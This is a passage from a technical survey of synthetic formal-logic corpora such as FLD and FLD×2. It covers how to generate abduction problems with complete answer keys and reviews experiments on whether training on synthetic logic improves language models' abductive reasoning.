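- **Unknown facts.** If every training example of modus ponens is about Alice being kind or Bob being smart, a model may learn a rule that works only for such content. The content should therefore be arbitrary. FLD×2 draws on about 100,000 words from the dictionary database WordNet, compared with about 15,000 for FLD.
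- **Illogical reasoning.** A model that has only seen H follow from F ∧ G and (F ∧ G) → H may also produce H when G is missing. The corpus needs examples where the premises are insufficient.
- **Diverse rules.** Proofs should use the axioms and vary in length, but they should also include common derived rules such as the syllogism and contraposition, which turns F → G into ¬G → ¬F. FLD×2 has about 50 rules and proofs of one to eight steps.
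- **Diverse wording.** Each formula should have many English forms, and FLD×2 adds more hand-written templates.

Derived rules are unnecessary by the completeness argument, but Morishita and colleagues include them because models handle long proofs badly.

The distractors apply the principle about illogical reasoning. For a premise F → H, the program adds a rule that needs one more condition, F ∧ G → H, and for a premise F ∧ G it adds F alone. In the earthquake example, a distractor of the first kind could be "If an earthquake occurs and the canary sings, the year ends." A model that applies this rule without checking whether the canary sings reaches a true conclusion by an invalid step. The rival rules in AbductionRules also have unmet conditions, so a model can misapply them in a similar way.

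FLD×2 contains 100,000 training problems and 5,000 each for validation and testing, with the three answers equally common. In the paper that introduced it, the corpus served mainly to train Llama models, whose scores then rose on a range of other benchmarks.

### How models do on FLD

In 2023, GPT-4, given ten solved examples, correctly answered 52.4% of FLD problems, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Only 12.8% of its answers included a correct proof, and this fell to 3.2% on the version with deeper proof trees. It seldom answered "unknown" and sometimes drew conclusions that did not follow from the facts it cited. These scores are now only of historical interest.

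Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) generated 1,100 FLD problems with proofs of up to 19 steps for *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*. GPT-4o answered 53.0% correctly, which is not much better than the 45% it would score by always answering "proved", since 100 of the answers are "unknown" and the rest are split equally between "proved" and "disproved". DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 77.2%, and 83.8% with a method that alternates between selecting facts and drawing an inference from them.

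The models' proofs were much worse than their answers. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o got every step right in 7.6% of its solutions and DeepSeek-R1 in 13.1%. A language model judged the steps, and it was over 98% accurate on 200 steps checked by hand. Llama 3.1 8B reached 40.9% on this strict measure after training on FLD and another deduction set, ProntoQA, and its accuracy on FLD answers rose from 31.7% to 67.5%.

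*Certify What You Plant* (2026), an audit of synthetic logic corpora, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and gpt-oss-120b at low reasoning effort on 763 FLD×2 problems in which the facts settle the question. In a comparison of wordings, gpt-oss-120b scored 59% on the original English and 66% on a reworded version, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58% and 63%. Some of the errors may therefore come from the awkward English, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash's gain is within the margin of error.

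The audit also casts doubt on the length labels. Of the corpora it examined, FLD×2 has the largest gap between the claimed depth of a proof and the depth that the problem requires. Random joining easily produces such gaps. If a program combines B and C into B ∧ C and later extracts B again, the proof is two steps longer but the problem is no harder. A distractor may also allow a shorter proof. At the same claimed length, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy is 20 to 40 points lower on problems whose proofs use a general rule, one that covers everything of a certain kind, and the length label does not record this. When the auditors built problems that required their stated depth, accuracy fell with depth. Among problems with fewer than 15 premises, it fell from 58% at up to seven steps to 17% at 13 or more. Gemma-4-31B, however, solved nearly all the constructed problems.

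FLD is still used as a test. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) includes 500 FLD problems in a set chosen so that no tested model would start with a near-perfect score. *JustLogic* (2025) reports that GPT-5.5 leads with 88.8% on its benchmark, a separate test of propositional deduction that also avoids relying on prior knowledge.

### Newer generators

Several recent generators again use a solver, to check problems that a program has already structured. *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (2025) describes one that builds a reasoning tree down from the goal and uses the theorem prover Prover9 at each stage to confirm that the new premises support what is above them. *Saturation-Driven Dataset Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning in the TPTP Ecosystem* (2025) starts from mathematical axioms and a graph of theorems derived from them. One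 of its tasks is to decide whether a theorem still follows after its premises are altered, and the prover Vampire supplies the correct answer. The labels are certain except where Vampire runs out of time, which no generator can wholly avoid in first-order logic.

A prover's method also affects the form of its proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) translates Vampire's proofs into a readable format, and one simple chain of implications becomes a proof by contradiction only because Vampire always proves things that way. Training on such proofs would teach models a roundabout way of reasoning that FLD's forward and backward steps do not impose.

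A generator can also use a logic in which the checks always finish. *QMFOL* (2026) uses monadic first-order logic, which has "all" and "some" but describes only properties of single things, not relations between them. Its 2,880 problems vary in the depth and width of the proof. From the smallest problems to the largest, accuracy fell by 9% for Qwen3.5-27B and by 13% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode, much less than T5's fell in 2023. *On the logical skills of large language models* (2025) generates statements of set theory whose truth is known in advance. *LogicPro* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses no proof rules. It turns 2,360 programming exercises into 540,000 reasoning problems and runs the programs to get the answers.

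Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, address unplanned proofs with a generator called ScaleLogic. It works backwards from several candidate conclusions and uses a new predicate for every premise it adds, so each statement has exactly one derivation. It leaves one candidate's proof tree intact and breaks each of the others by removing a single fact or rule, or by adding or removing a "not" inside one, so that the conclusion no longer follows. The model has to find the candidate that can still be proved.

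The generator offers five logics, from "if … then" alone up to one with "and", "not", "or" and "all". Wang and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning until they reached 90% accuracy and found that the number of training steps grew as a power of the proof depth. The exponent was 1.05 for the simplest logic and 2.60 for the richest, so doubling the depth roughly doubles the training needed for the simplest and multiplies it by six for the richest. Long proofs therefore take a lot of training to learn, but the amount grows more slowly than the number of possible trees would suggest.

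When derivations are unique, every predicate in an intact tree except the one in the conclusion occurs twice, once where a fact or rule establishes it and once where a rule uses it. Removing a fact leaves a predicate that occurs only once, so without distractors a model could detect the broken tree by counting predicates. ScaleLogic adds a few distracting rules, which make counting less reliable.

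## Turning a proof generator into an abduction generator

Near the end of the paper that introduced FLD, Morishita and colleagues describe abduction as deriving hidden premises from a conclusion and the visible premises. They suggest that synthetic abduction corpora based on formal logic "can be generated similarly", but do not say how. Their next corpus, FLD×2, again contains only deduction problems. Other researchers have since generated abduction problems from logic and trained models on them.

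An abduction generator can reuse much of FLD's program unchanged, including the steps that grow proof trees, add distractors and translate formulas into English. FLD's "unknown" items, whose proofs lack a leaf, are already abduction problems without an answer key.

The hard part is producing the answer key. In deduction, one proof is enough to justify the label "proved", and adding facts cannot invalidate the proof. In abduction, labeling one candidate as the gold answer also requires showing that no other candidate explains the observation, and a proof tree does not show that. Researchers have built missing-premise problems in three ways, which differ in how much they establish about the other candidates.

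### Deleting a premise

The simplest method is to delete a leaf from a finished proof and store it as the gold answer. Researchers already delete premises to teach models to notice when one is missing. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a competition entry on syllogisms, describes a program that generates valid arguments from 256 rules. A script then replaces an essential premise in some of them with one on another subject, such as a premise about clouds in an argument about dogs. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) applies the idea to problems in ordinary language. A language model breaks each problem into a graph of reasoning steps, and the pipeline uses the graph to remove a premise and records what is missing. A language model also filters out problems that are still answerable.

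For that purpose, it is enough that the conclusion no longer follows. An abduction problem must also credit every correct answer, and the lamp shows how deletion fails to do this. Take the version of the proof in which the working bulb is a leaf:

```
Q
├── B ∧ C → Q
├── B
│   ├── A
│   └── A → B
└── C
```

Suppose the program deletes C, "the bulb works", and stores it as the only answer. It then adds distractors, including D → C, "if someone has fitted a new bulb, the bulb works". D now explains the light too, but a model that answers D gets no credit. Any distractor whose conclusion is C or Q can have this effect.

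A distractor can also make the stored answer wrong. If the program adds C → ¬B, "if the bulb works, the circuit is not closed", then C contradicts the theory, which still entails B. No single fact other than Q explains the light any more, so the right answer is "none". FLD's first version contained contradictory items, so such accidents are plausible.

Deleting a rule causes more trouble. If the program deletes A → B and keeps C, the plain fact B completes the proof. It is shorter than the deleted rule and assumes no more, because the theory contains A, and given A the two are equivalent. Six rules with one or two conditions taken from A, B and C also complete the proof, including the deleted one. Three conclude B, from A, from C or from both, and three conclude Q from the same conditions. "If the bulb works, the circuit is closed" therefore completes the proof just as well as "if the switch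 is on, the circuit is closed", although it makes no sense as an explanation of how lamps work.

The improved distractors in FLD×2 make deletion even less reliable. For a premise such as A → B, Morishita and colleagues add a rule with an extra condition, such as A ∧ E → B. This distractor is harmless while A → B is present, but once the program deletes A → B, E also becomes a correct answer, since A and E together give B. For a premise A ∧ E, they add A alone. If the program then deletes A ∧ E, the stored answer is partly redundant, because E is enough. These distractors suit deduction because each lacks one condition, but abduction requires supplying a missing condition.

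Grading answers only by an entailment check would give credit for B, D and E in these examples, but also for Q itself and "the switch is off".

### Testing every candidate

For ProofWriter, Tafjord and colleagues test every possible missing fact for each observation instead of using deletion. If D explains the light, D is on the list, even if no one planned it. This method would have caught most of the errors above, but the lists still need a consistency test and, as the omission of "Dave is white" suggests, a second prover.

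The disadvantage is that the generator has little control over the problems. In D0-Ab, the set built from the shallowest theories, a question has between 0 and 15 alternative missing facts, with an average of 0.8. In D5-Ab, the average is 1.2 and the maximum is 9. Some of its completed proofs have 11 steps, but most have only one. Each candidate is also a single fact, so if a proof lacks two facts, or a rule, the stored answer is "None" even though adding the missing premises would complete the proof.

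### Choosing the hypothesis first

A generator can also start with the hypothesis and compute what follows from it. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced this method for knowledge graphs in *Advancing Abductive Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs through Complex Logical Hypothesis Generation*. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of two entities and the relation between them, such as (lupus, treated with, hydroxychloroquine).

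In this setting, a hypothesis H is a query written with "and", "or", "not" and "there is". Running it on a graph G returns [H]_G, the set of entities for which it is true. The generator samples a query, runs it and stores the resulting set as the observation. The model receives only the set and must write a query that returns it.

*Controllable Logical Hypothesis Generation for Abductive Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which several hypotheses could explain what lupus, antiphospholipid syndrome and Sjögren's syndrome have in common. One is that they are chronic autoimmune diseases that produce autoantibodies. Another is that hydroxychloroquine treats them. A third is that women of reproductive age who carry a certain gene variant are susceptible to them. All three are plausible, and which one is useful depends on what the person wants to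 know.

Gao and colleagues sample the same number of hypotheses from each of 13 logical patterns and limit observations to 32 entities. They also break hypotheses of five complex patterns into parts and run each part separately, which gives the model simpler training examples.

Choosing the hypothesis first guarantees that every problem has at least one answer, but there may be many. On DBpedia50, a small graph with 24,624 entities and 351 relations, Gao and colleagues found an average of 50 reasonable hypotheses per observation. They therefore compare the set a hypothesis returns with the observation, instead of comparing formulas. *One Hypothesis Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the same standard because different hypotheses may return the same set.

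They use three measures of how well the two sets match:

- Jaccard is the number of shared entities divided by the number in either set.
- Dice is twice the number of shared entities divided by the sum of the two sizes. This is the same formula as set F1.
- Overlap is the number of shared entities divided by the size of the smaller set.

Suppose a query returns the three diseases and one more. Its Jaccard score is 3/4, its Dice score is 6/7 and its Overlap score is 1. Overlap is lenient, since a query that returns every entity in the graph also scores 1. Gao and colleagues report all three scores and combine them in the training reward, because Jaccard alone drops sharply after small mistakes and makes training unstable.

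Their model is a small transformer trained on the graph itself, first on sampled pairs and then by reinforcement learning. Users can also impose a condition on the hypothesis, such as a logical pattern or an entity it must mention. On the FB15k-237 graph, the earlier method of Bai and colleagues, which takes no conditions, reached a Jaccard score of 61.4%, while the new model averaged 64.3% over five kinds of condition. Some of the gain is probably because the conditions come from the sampled hypothesis and so also serve as hints.

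General-purpose language models did far worse on the same task. GPT-5 scored 18.7%, and GPT-4o, Kimi K2, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 2.1% and 3.1%. Their prompts included the facts within two steps of the observed entities. This comparison is weak evidence of reasoning ability, because the small model had learned the graph in training. The scoring also penalises outside knowledge. Grok-3 described a group of singers that included Justin Bieber as artists who have made hip-hop, which the graph does not record. Gao and colleagues adopt the open-world assumption, but their scoring treats a missing triple as false.

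Two other findings show that a hypothesis can easily match the observation without explaining it well. Without a condition on the number of relations, the model tended to write long hypotheses and struggled to produce any with a single relation. When the condition was an apparently unrelated entity, the BAFTA Award for Best Sound, the model satisfied it by attaching the award to an otherwise good hypothesis with "or". Gao and colleagues count this as a success, but a minimality test would remove the award.

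This task fits the formal definition of abduction only loosely, because the observation is a set and nothing is missing from the graph. The hypothesis describes what the observed entities have in common, much as the formulas in ABD describe which objects are abnormal. But the recipe has the advantage that one sampled pair supplies two tasks. *Unifying Deductive and Abductive Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs with Masked Diffusion Model* (2025) treats finding the entities that answer a query as deduction and finding a query for given entities as abduction.

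The recipe also works for rules and facts. From the original lamp theory, a program could choose D, derive everything that follows from the theory with D, and remove what already followed without it. C and Q remain, and either can serve as the observation. If the program chooses Q, the problem has a known answer, D, and a known gap of two steps. But C also explains Q, so the program needs the solver to find the other answers.

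A second observation can rule out some of them. Suppose the theory also contains D → F, "if someone has fitted a new bulb, there is an empty box in the bin", and the person sees both the light and the box. C explains only the light, whereas D explains both.

| Recipe | Does each problem have an answer? | Is the answer list complete? | Control over the missing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a leaf | yes, unless a distractor contradicts it | no | good |
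| Test every candidate | not always; "none" is allowed | yes, among the candidates tested | poor |
| Choose the hypothesis first | yes, if it is consistent with the theory | no | good |

### A repaired procedure

These recipes have different weaknesses, so a generator can combine parts of them. The following procedure is a proposal, not a published algorithm. It takes its proofs, distractors and wording from FLD, its exhaustive search from ProofWriter, and its consistency test from the formal definition.

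1. Grow a proof tree with the observation, Q, as its root.
2. Delete one or more leaves and record them as the planned answer.
3. Add the distractors. Call the remaining leaves and the distractors T.
4. Fix the abducibles. For facts, these could be every statement built from the names and predicates in T, together with its negation, but excluding Q.
5. Check that T is consistent and entails neither Q nor ¬Q. Discard the problem otherwise.
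6. List the candidates up to a chosen size, with single statements before pairs.
7. Test each candidate H with a solver. Keep it if T with H entails Q and is consistent. If the solver runs out of time on any candidate, discard the problem.
8. Apply a preference, such as having no redundant part, and state it in the question.
9. Store all the answers that remain, or "none" if there are none.
10. Translate T and Q into English, and specify the form the answer should take.

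Step 5 has to follow step 3 because a distractor can restore the proof that the deletion broke. Step 7 also has to cover the planned answer, since a distractor may contradict it.

To test this on the lamp example, suppose the program grows the larger tree, which has D and D → C as leaves, and deletes D. It then adds two distractors about a statement E, "the lamp is on display in a shop". They are E → C, "if the lamp is on display, the bulb works", and E → ¬A, "if the lamp is on display, the switch is off". The abducibles are A, B, C, D, E and their negations.

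Five of these ten candidates pass the entailment test: C, D, E, ¬A and ¬B. E, ¬A and ¬B contradict T, which contains the fact that the switch is on, so the answer set is C and D. Deletion alone would store only D. Preferring the least presumptive explanation would leave C, and preferring the most basic one would leave D.

Step 8 requires the preference to be in the question because a model otherwise can't tell which of two valid answers to give. For example, in the prompt that *CEDAR-GRPO* uses for AbductionRules, the model must give exactly one fact and no rule, and prefer "a direct, minimal explanation". For the lamp, that wording points to C. The missing fact in AbductionRules problems may prove the query or its negation, so a generator could also use ¬Q as the observation.

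### Counting the candidates

A problem with 10 predicates, such as "is kind", and 5 individuals has 50 possible facts, or 100 with their negations, which form 4,950 pairs. Each candidate takes at most two solver calls. The table gives the estimated time for 100,000 problems, the size of the FLD×2 training set, assuming one processor makes 1,000 calls a second.

| Size of hypothesis | Candidates per problem | Solver calls per problem | Time for 100,000 problems |
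|---|---|---|---|
| One statement | 100 | 200 | 5.6 hours |
| Two statements | 4,950 | 9,900 | 11 days |
| Three statements | 161,700 | 323,400 | 1 year |

The program can therefore search for missing facts and missing pairs in reasonable time, and even for triples if the work is spread over many processors. It can also avoid most of the calls. A single statement contradicts T exactly when T entails its negation, whatever the observation, so one pass over the statements finds everything that T settles. In the lamp problem, T settles A, B and E, so only C, D and their negations need the entailment test. The program can also skip pairs that contain a successful single statement, because the other statement is redundant. The remaining pairs still need their own consistency test, because two statements can each be consistent with T but contradict it together.

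Searching for missing rules takes less computation than one might expect, because many rules are equivalent. With 10 predicates, there are 3,240 rules of the form "anyone with these one or two properties has (or lacks) that one", where the conditions may also be negative. "Anyone kind is smart" is equivalent to "anyone not smart is not kind", and a rule with two conditions can be written in three equivalent ways. Only 1,140 of the rules differ in meaning, fewer than the pairs of facts. The scoring must therefore accept any rule equivalent to a stored one.

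These counts assume that every solver call finishes, but in full first-order logic some never do. FLD's examples may avoid this problem, because the basic statements that Morishita and colleagues describe are either whole propositions, such as "an earthquake occurs", or predicates applied to one thing, such as "Peter runs". Both tests always finish in a logic without relations between things. With 10 predicates like "runs", there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of thing to consider, one for each combination of properties.

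A generator that needs relations can use small closed worlds instead, as Batzoglou does in ABD. The English version must then state that the list of objects is complete. Otherwise, if the five people named in a problem are all kind, the solver will derive that everyone is kind, but a careful reader will not.

### Setting the difficulty

The repaired procedure gives a designer several settings to vary independently.

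| Setting | How to change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the gap | delete a leaf nearer to Q or further from it | C is one rule away from Q, and D is two |
| Number of missing statements | delete several leaves | deleting A and D leaves no single fact that explains the light |
| Kind of missing statement | delete a fact or a rule | A, or A → B |
| Number of valid answers | add rules with the same conclusion, or another observation | D → C adds D; the empty box rules out C |
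| Tempting wrong answers | add distractors that lead to a contradiction | E, the lamp on display |

Each extra deleted fact multiplies the number of correct answers. If the program deletes both A and D, four pairs of facts explain the light, because either A or B will close the circuit and either C or D will supply a working bulb. A designer who wants two missing facts and one correct pair has to remove the alternatives by restricting the abducibles or adding observations.

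The depth label may also be too high, because the audit of synthetic corpora that examined FLD×2 found that many proofs were longer than the problem required. For each stored answer, the program should find the shortest proof of Q that uses it and record that proof's length as the answer's depth. Different answers to the same problem will often have different depths.

Deleting a premise can leave a clue to the answer, as in ScaleLogic's broken proof trees. In the original lamp theory, A, B and C each appear twice, but D appears only once, as the condition of a rule. A model could learn to name whichever condition appears once and ignore the observation. Adding an unrelated rule, such as "if the cat is asleep, the house is quiet", creates a second such condition, so the model needs the observation to tell which one matters. The generator can also pair each theory with two observations that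 have different answers. As a final check, a model trained without the observations should do no better than guessing, unlike the premise-writing model that Sprague and colleagues retrained in this way.

### What random content removes

FLD's random words do no harm in deduction, because whether a conclusion follows does not depend on what the statements are about. Whether a hypothesis meets the four conditions for an explanation does not depend on the subject matter either, but choosing between explanations does.

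In the version of the lamp proof with invented content, "the hamburger answers" (C) and "Peter runs" (D) both explain why the lodger exits. A reader can see that D is no more probable than C, but can't tell whether the hamburger often answers when Peter doesn't run. With a real lamp, the reader would have a rough idea how often people change bulbs, and would want to know whether the lamp worked yesterday.

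Salimi and colleagues list simplicity, coherence and predictive power among the qualities that people might use to select an explanation. A generator can measure simplicity by counting statements, but it cannot measure how well a hypothesis fits the rest of what people know, because the problem has no connection to that knowledge. Such a corpus can therefore teach or test how to find hypotheses that complete a proof, but not how to judge which of them is plausible.

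Ordinary words alone do not solve this, since ProofWriter's arbitrary rules also give a reader no reason to prefer one answer to another. But if the content makes sense, a model may recognise the answer without using the theory, which random content was meant to prevent.

The reworded FOLIO problems of Cotnareanu and colleagues are a compromise. Their content is sensible, and the missing premise is a link most readers can supply between two terms, such as "all professors are teachers". A generator could do the same with its own proofs if its vocabulary contained pairs of related terms. But if a broken proof needs the link in the wrong direction, such as "all teachers are professors", the formally correct answer is false. Even when the link is true, the model only has to recall it and has no rival explanations to weigh.

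### Adding probabilities

A generator could also build plausibility into the problem by giving each possible assumption a probability. The following example again uses the lamp, and assumes that the light is on exactly when the bulb works. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has fitted a new bulb, which always works. If nobody has, there is a 60% chance that the old one works. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a new bulb, given that the light is on, is

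P(D | Q) = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.16

The better explanation is that the old bulb works. If the lamp was dead yesterday, the chance that the old bulb works might be only 2%, and the result changes to

P(D | Q) = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.85

The formulas and the answer set are the same in both cases, but the better explanation differs. A generator could state the probabilities in the question, compute the gold answer exactly, and then change one number to produce a matched problem with the opposite answer. Comparing a model's answers to the two problems would show whether it uses the probabilities or only the rules.

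The same method extends to hypotheses with several assumptions. If the assumptions are independent, their probabilities multiply. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the most probable set of assumptions has the lowest total cost, as in Stickel's system. This also answers Poole's objection to counting assumptions. Two common diseases with a probability of 30% each have a joint probability of 9%, so together they are more probable than a single rare disease with a probability of 1%, even though they require two assumptions.

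The lamp theory allows other causes of the light, so the generator must either rule them out or assign them probabilities too. Invented probabilities also test only whether a model can use likelihoods given in the question. To test whether the model can judge likelihood itself, the estimates would have to come from outside the generator, either from surveys or, as in PACS, from a language model. The solver could still guarantee that every stored hypothesis explains the observation, but the accuracy of the ranking would depend on the estimates.

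## Whether training on synthetic logic improves abduction

Nobody has trained a model on the output of the repaired generator, so the case for doing so rests on related experiments. The researchers who proposed abduction corpora trained models on deduction alone and tested them on abduction. Others have trained models directly on abduction tasks, some generated from logic and some written by people.

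### Training on deduction alone

Morishita and colleagues used a method they call Additional Logic Training on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They trained each model once through the 100,000 deduction problems of FLD×2, about 100 million tokens, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the text on which Meta first trained the larger model. The models learned to write the proof and the answer when given the facts and the statement to prove. Morishita and colleagues then tested them on 31 other benchmarks, with three or five solved examples in the prompt, and averaged the scores over five runs. The table shows six of the nine logic benchmarks.

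| Benchmark | Kind of task | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbductionRules | missing fact | 52.4% | 85.5% | 84.0% | 95.7% |
| ART | choice between two events | 73.4% | 76.1% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| ReClor | exam questions, some on assumptions | 28.7% | 29.4% | 33.7% | 36.3% |
| RobustLR | deduction from rules | 43.2% | 62.6% | 49.6% | 81.6% |
| LogicNLI | deduction from rules | 28.5% | 42.0% | 34.9% | 50.9% |
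| FOLIO | deduction, expert-written | 50.0% | 54.5% | 58.9% | 66.7% |

Training on deduction removed about 70% of both models' errors on AbductionRules. The smaller model gained 33 points, its largest gain on any of the nine logic benchmarks, including the deductive ones.

Morishita and colleagues say that the models improved on abductive tasks in general, but the ART results give little support for this. The larger model gained 0.1 points, less than the variation between runs. The smaller model gained 2.7 points, which is probably a real but small effect.

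### Shared logic or a familiar format?

Morishita and colleagues explain the gains by saying that abduction looks different from deduction but shares its logical fundamentals. The models may instead have become used to short artificial sentences about facts and rules, which both FLD×2 and AbductionRules contain.

Familiarity with facts and rules cannot fully explain the gains. The same training on PARARULE-Plus, an older corpus that also consists of facts and rules, raised the average over the nine logic benchmarks by only 0.9 points for the smaller model and 0.3 for the larger. RuleTaker raised it by 4.0 points for each, and FLD×2 by 9.4 and 8.7. The content of the corpus therefore matters, but only two of the nine benchmarks are abductive, so the average doesn't show what caused the gain on AbductionRules.

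A narrower version of the shared-logic explanation seems most likely. To solve an AbductionRules item, the model has to find the rule that concludes the observation, compare its conditions with the facts and name the missing one. FLD×2 trains the first two steps directly. Its distractors include rules with one unmet condition, and in a third of its problems the answer is "unknown" because something is missing. A model that has learned to detect a missing condition then only has to name it. When Morishita and colleagues trained the smaller model on a version of the corpus without such distractors, its logic average fell from 52.2% to 49.9%, the largest drop from removing any single design feature.

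This explanation also accounts for the results on ART. Carl's story about the tortillas contains no rules with conditions to check, so practice at checking conditions helps little. The explanation also predicts smaller gains on problems where the missing fact is several steps from the observation. AbductionRules can't test that prediction because all its gaps are one step long.

### Keeping what the model already knows

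Synthetic deduction problems are full of invented facts, and a model that trains on them may lose some of its knowledge of the real world. To prevent this, Morishita and colleagues trained the models to predict only the proof and the answer, not the facts in the problem. They also used Recall Adam, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) that penalises moving the parameters far from their original values.

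They report that models trained without Recall Adam did worse than models with no logic training. Their detailed figures are for PARARULE-Plus. The smaller model averaged 47.9% over all benchmarks before training, 48.1% after training with Recall Adam and 43.5% after training without it. Without Recall Adam, its mathematics score fell from 39.6% to 29.1%. For the larger model, the three averages were 60.0%, 60.4% and 58.8%. PARARULE-Plus hardly helped even with Recall Adam, so these figures show that the optimizer prevents damage, but not how much of the much larger gain from FLD×2 would remain without it.

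A corpus with random content can't teach a model which explanations are plausible, and careless training on one might make the model forget what it already knows about plausibility, which abduction requires. But the corpus need not teach plausibility if the model keeps its earlier knowledge. After training on FLD×2, the larger model's score rose from 45.8% to 51.3% on HELP, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and from 84.0% to 87.2% on RTE, a similar test. Such problems often need an unstated premise, such as that anyone who is dancing is moving. Since FLD×2 contains no such facts, the model must have combined older knowledge with its new practice in logic. Its score did not rise on SNLI, a third test of the same type.

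### Random strings against meaningful sentences

An alternative is to train on logic problems whose content makes sense. *Disentangling Logic* (Hua, Zhu et al., 2025) compares the two approaches. Its benchmark, ContextHub, starts from 256 logical templates, about half of them labelled abductive. In the abstract version of each problem, random strings such as "vxkgr" stand for the statements. In the contextualized versions, a language model turns the template into a paragraph about geography, health or another subject.

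In one study, researchers trained three Qwen models and GPT-3.5 on either 1,280 abstract problems or 1,280 contextualized ones. Models trained on abstract problems did well on new abstract problems but much worse on contextualized ones, especially the harder ones. Models trained on contextualized problems did well on both. Variety of subject matter doesn't seem to be the reason, since training GPT-3.5 on a single subject often worked as well as training it on a mixture.

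This need not contradict the FLD×2 principle that content should be arbitrary, because the two versions of the ContextHub problems also differ in notation. The abstract problems are close to formulas, such as "(vxkgr or caunc) → ybyz", while the contextualized ones are ordinary paragraphs from which the reader has to extract the logic. FLD×2 puts random content into English sentences, so it gives practice in reading that ContextHub's abstract problems do not. The paragraphs are also much harder. On the hardest deductive problems, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 83.5% on the abstract version and between 40% and 53% on the contextualized ones.

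Some of that difficulty may come from errors in the paragraphs. In the template for one printed item about an opera, the performance goes smoothly if the orchestra plays flawlessly or the tenor forgets his lines, but in the English version it does not go smoothly under the same conditions. Such errors are probably rare, since human checks found that at least 96% of sampled paragraphs matched their templates.

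The abductive items are also not abductive in the sense used so far. One of them runs as follows:

- If the land has risen or erosion has shaped it, the area has tall, steep mountains.
- The area does not have such mountains.
- Can one determine whether erosion has shaped the land?

One ContextHub question asks whether erosion has shaped the land, given that the mountains would be there if it had and that they are not. The answer is that it has not, which follows with certainty by contraposition, a deductive step. If the mountains were there, abduction would propose uplift or erosion as an explanation, but the right answer to ContextHub's question would be that nothing follows about erosion. In all four printed examples of abduction, the observation is that a conclusion is false. In three of them the answer follows by contraposition, and in the fourth the statement cannot be determined.

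Hua and colleagues found that most models did worse on the abductive items than on the deductive ones. They attributed 25% of 970 GPT-4o errors on the easier problems, deductive and abductive combined, to a weak grasp of contraposition. They break down their results after training by difficulty and not by type of reasoning, so ContextHub is evidence about the wording of training problems and only indirectly about abduction.

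### Training on abduction itself

*Beyond 'Aha!'* (2025) describes a three-stage method for training a model in deduction, induction and abduction. The first stage trains each ability separately, on tasks that a program generates and whose answers it can check. The second merges the results "in parameter space". Merging generally means combining the parameters of several trained versions of one model, for example by averaging them, and it needs no further training. The third stage is reinforcement learning on a particular domain such as mathematics.

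The pipeline improved performance by more than 10% over the ordinary instruction-trained models, and the final stage added a further gain for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Because the benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and science, the results show that practice in the three abilities can help with other reasoning, but not whether it improves abduction. The overall gain also comes from all three abilities combined, so measuring abduction's share would require repeating the merge without it.

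*CEDAR-GRPO* is the more relevant experiment because it tests abduction before and after training. Salimi and colleagues trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 1,920 problems, with 480 more for validation. The full set of 2,400 has two parts:

| Part | Sources | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | missing facts from AbductionRules; rules behind two simple ciphers; rules that transform lists | 800 |
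| Selection | UniADILR; choosing the cause of an everyday event; judging whether a proposed cause entails a phenomenon; judging evidence on climate claims | 1,600 |

Only part of this training data is synthetic logic, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of a corpus produced by a proof generator. One of the sources, CauseLogics, isn't strictly abductive. The model receives facts, rules and a possible cause, and only has to check whether they entail the phenomenon.

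The training method, GRPO, has the model write four answers to each problem and rewards each one by comparison with the other three. The reward has three parts with equal weight:

R = (correctness + coverage + direction) ÷ 3

Correctness is 1 or 0. A program compares the answer with the gold answer or, where the answer is code, runs it. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, judges the other two parts, coverage and direction, by reading the reasoning. Coverage is the share of the observation's details that the reasoning accounts for. Direction is 1 if the reasoning goes from the evidence to the explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and argues back to the evidence, and 0.5 if it is mixed.

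For example, one ART story has Brad gazing into a fountain and then walking away, whistling happily. The two candidate explanations are that he wished on a shooting star or that he made a wish with a penny. The model trained with all three rewards chose the penny, and its reasoning cited his looking down into the fountain. The reasoning from the model trained only for correctness included an assumption that he had seen the star reflected in the water.

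Salimi and colleagues tested the models on 11 tasks that were not in the training set. Every model improved on every task, by an average of 7.4 points over the untrained model and 2.7 points over a model rewarded only for correctness. On ART, the gains over the untrained models ranged from 3.3 to 8.3 points. On NeuLR, the only test that requires inferring a missing fact in formal logic, three of the models gained 3.3, 4.0 and 5.5 points. With 400 questions and scores near 35%, each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so these gains are modest, though all three are positive.

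Much of the average gain comes from one task, a set of murder mysteries, on which the four models' accuracy rose from 20–26% to 47–57%. These stories normally have two suspects, so guessing would score about 50%. Before training, the models scored far below chance, which suggests that many of their answers were unusable, and training brought them roughly to chance.

Four of the 11 tasks are controls that do not involve abduction, such as tracking where characters believe an object is. With the murder mysteries left out, the gains on these controls can be compared with the gains on the other six tasks, which Salimi and colleagues treat as abductive or close to it.

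| Model | Six abductive or related tasks | Four controls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.5 points | 7.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4.8 points | 5.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.2 points | 2.7 points |

For two of these three models, scores improved at least as much on the controls as on the abductive tasks. The training clearly helped, but much of the effect looks like a general improvement in reasoning or in following instructions.

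### What a reward lets through

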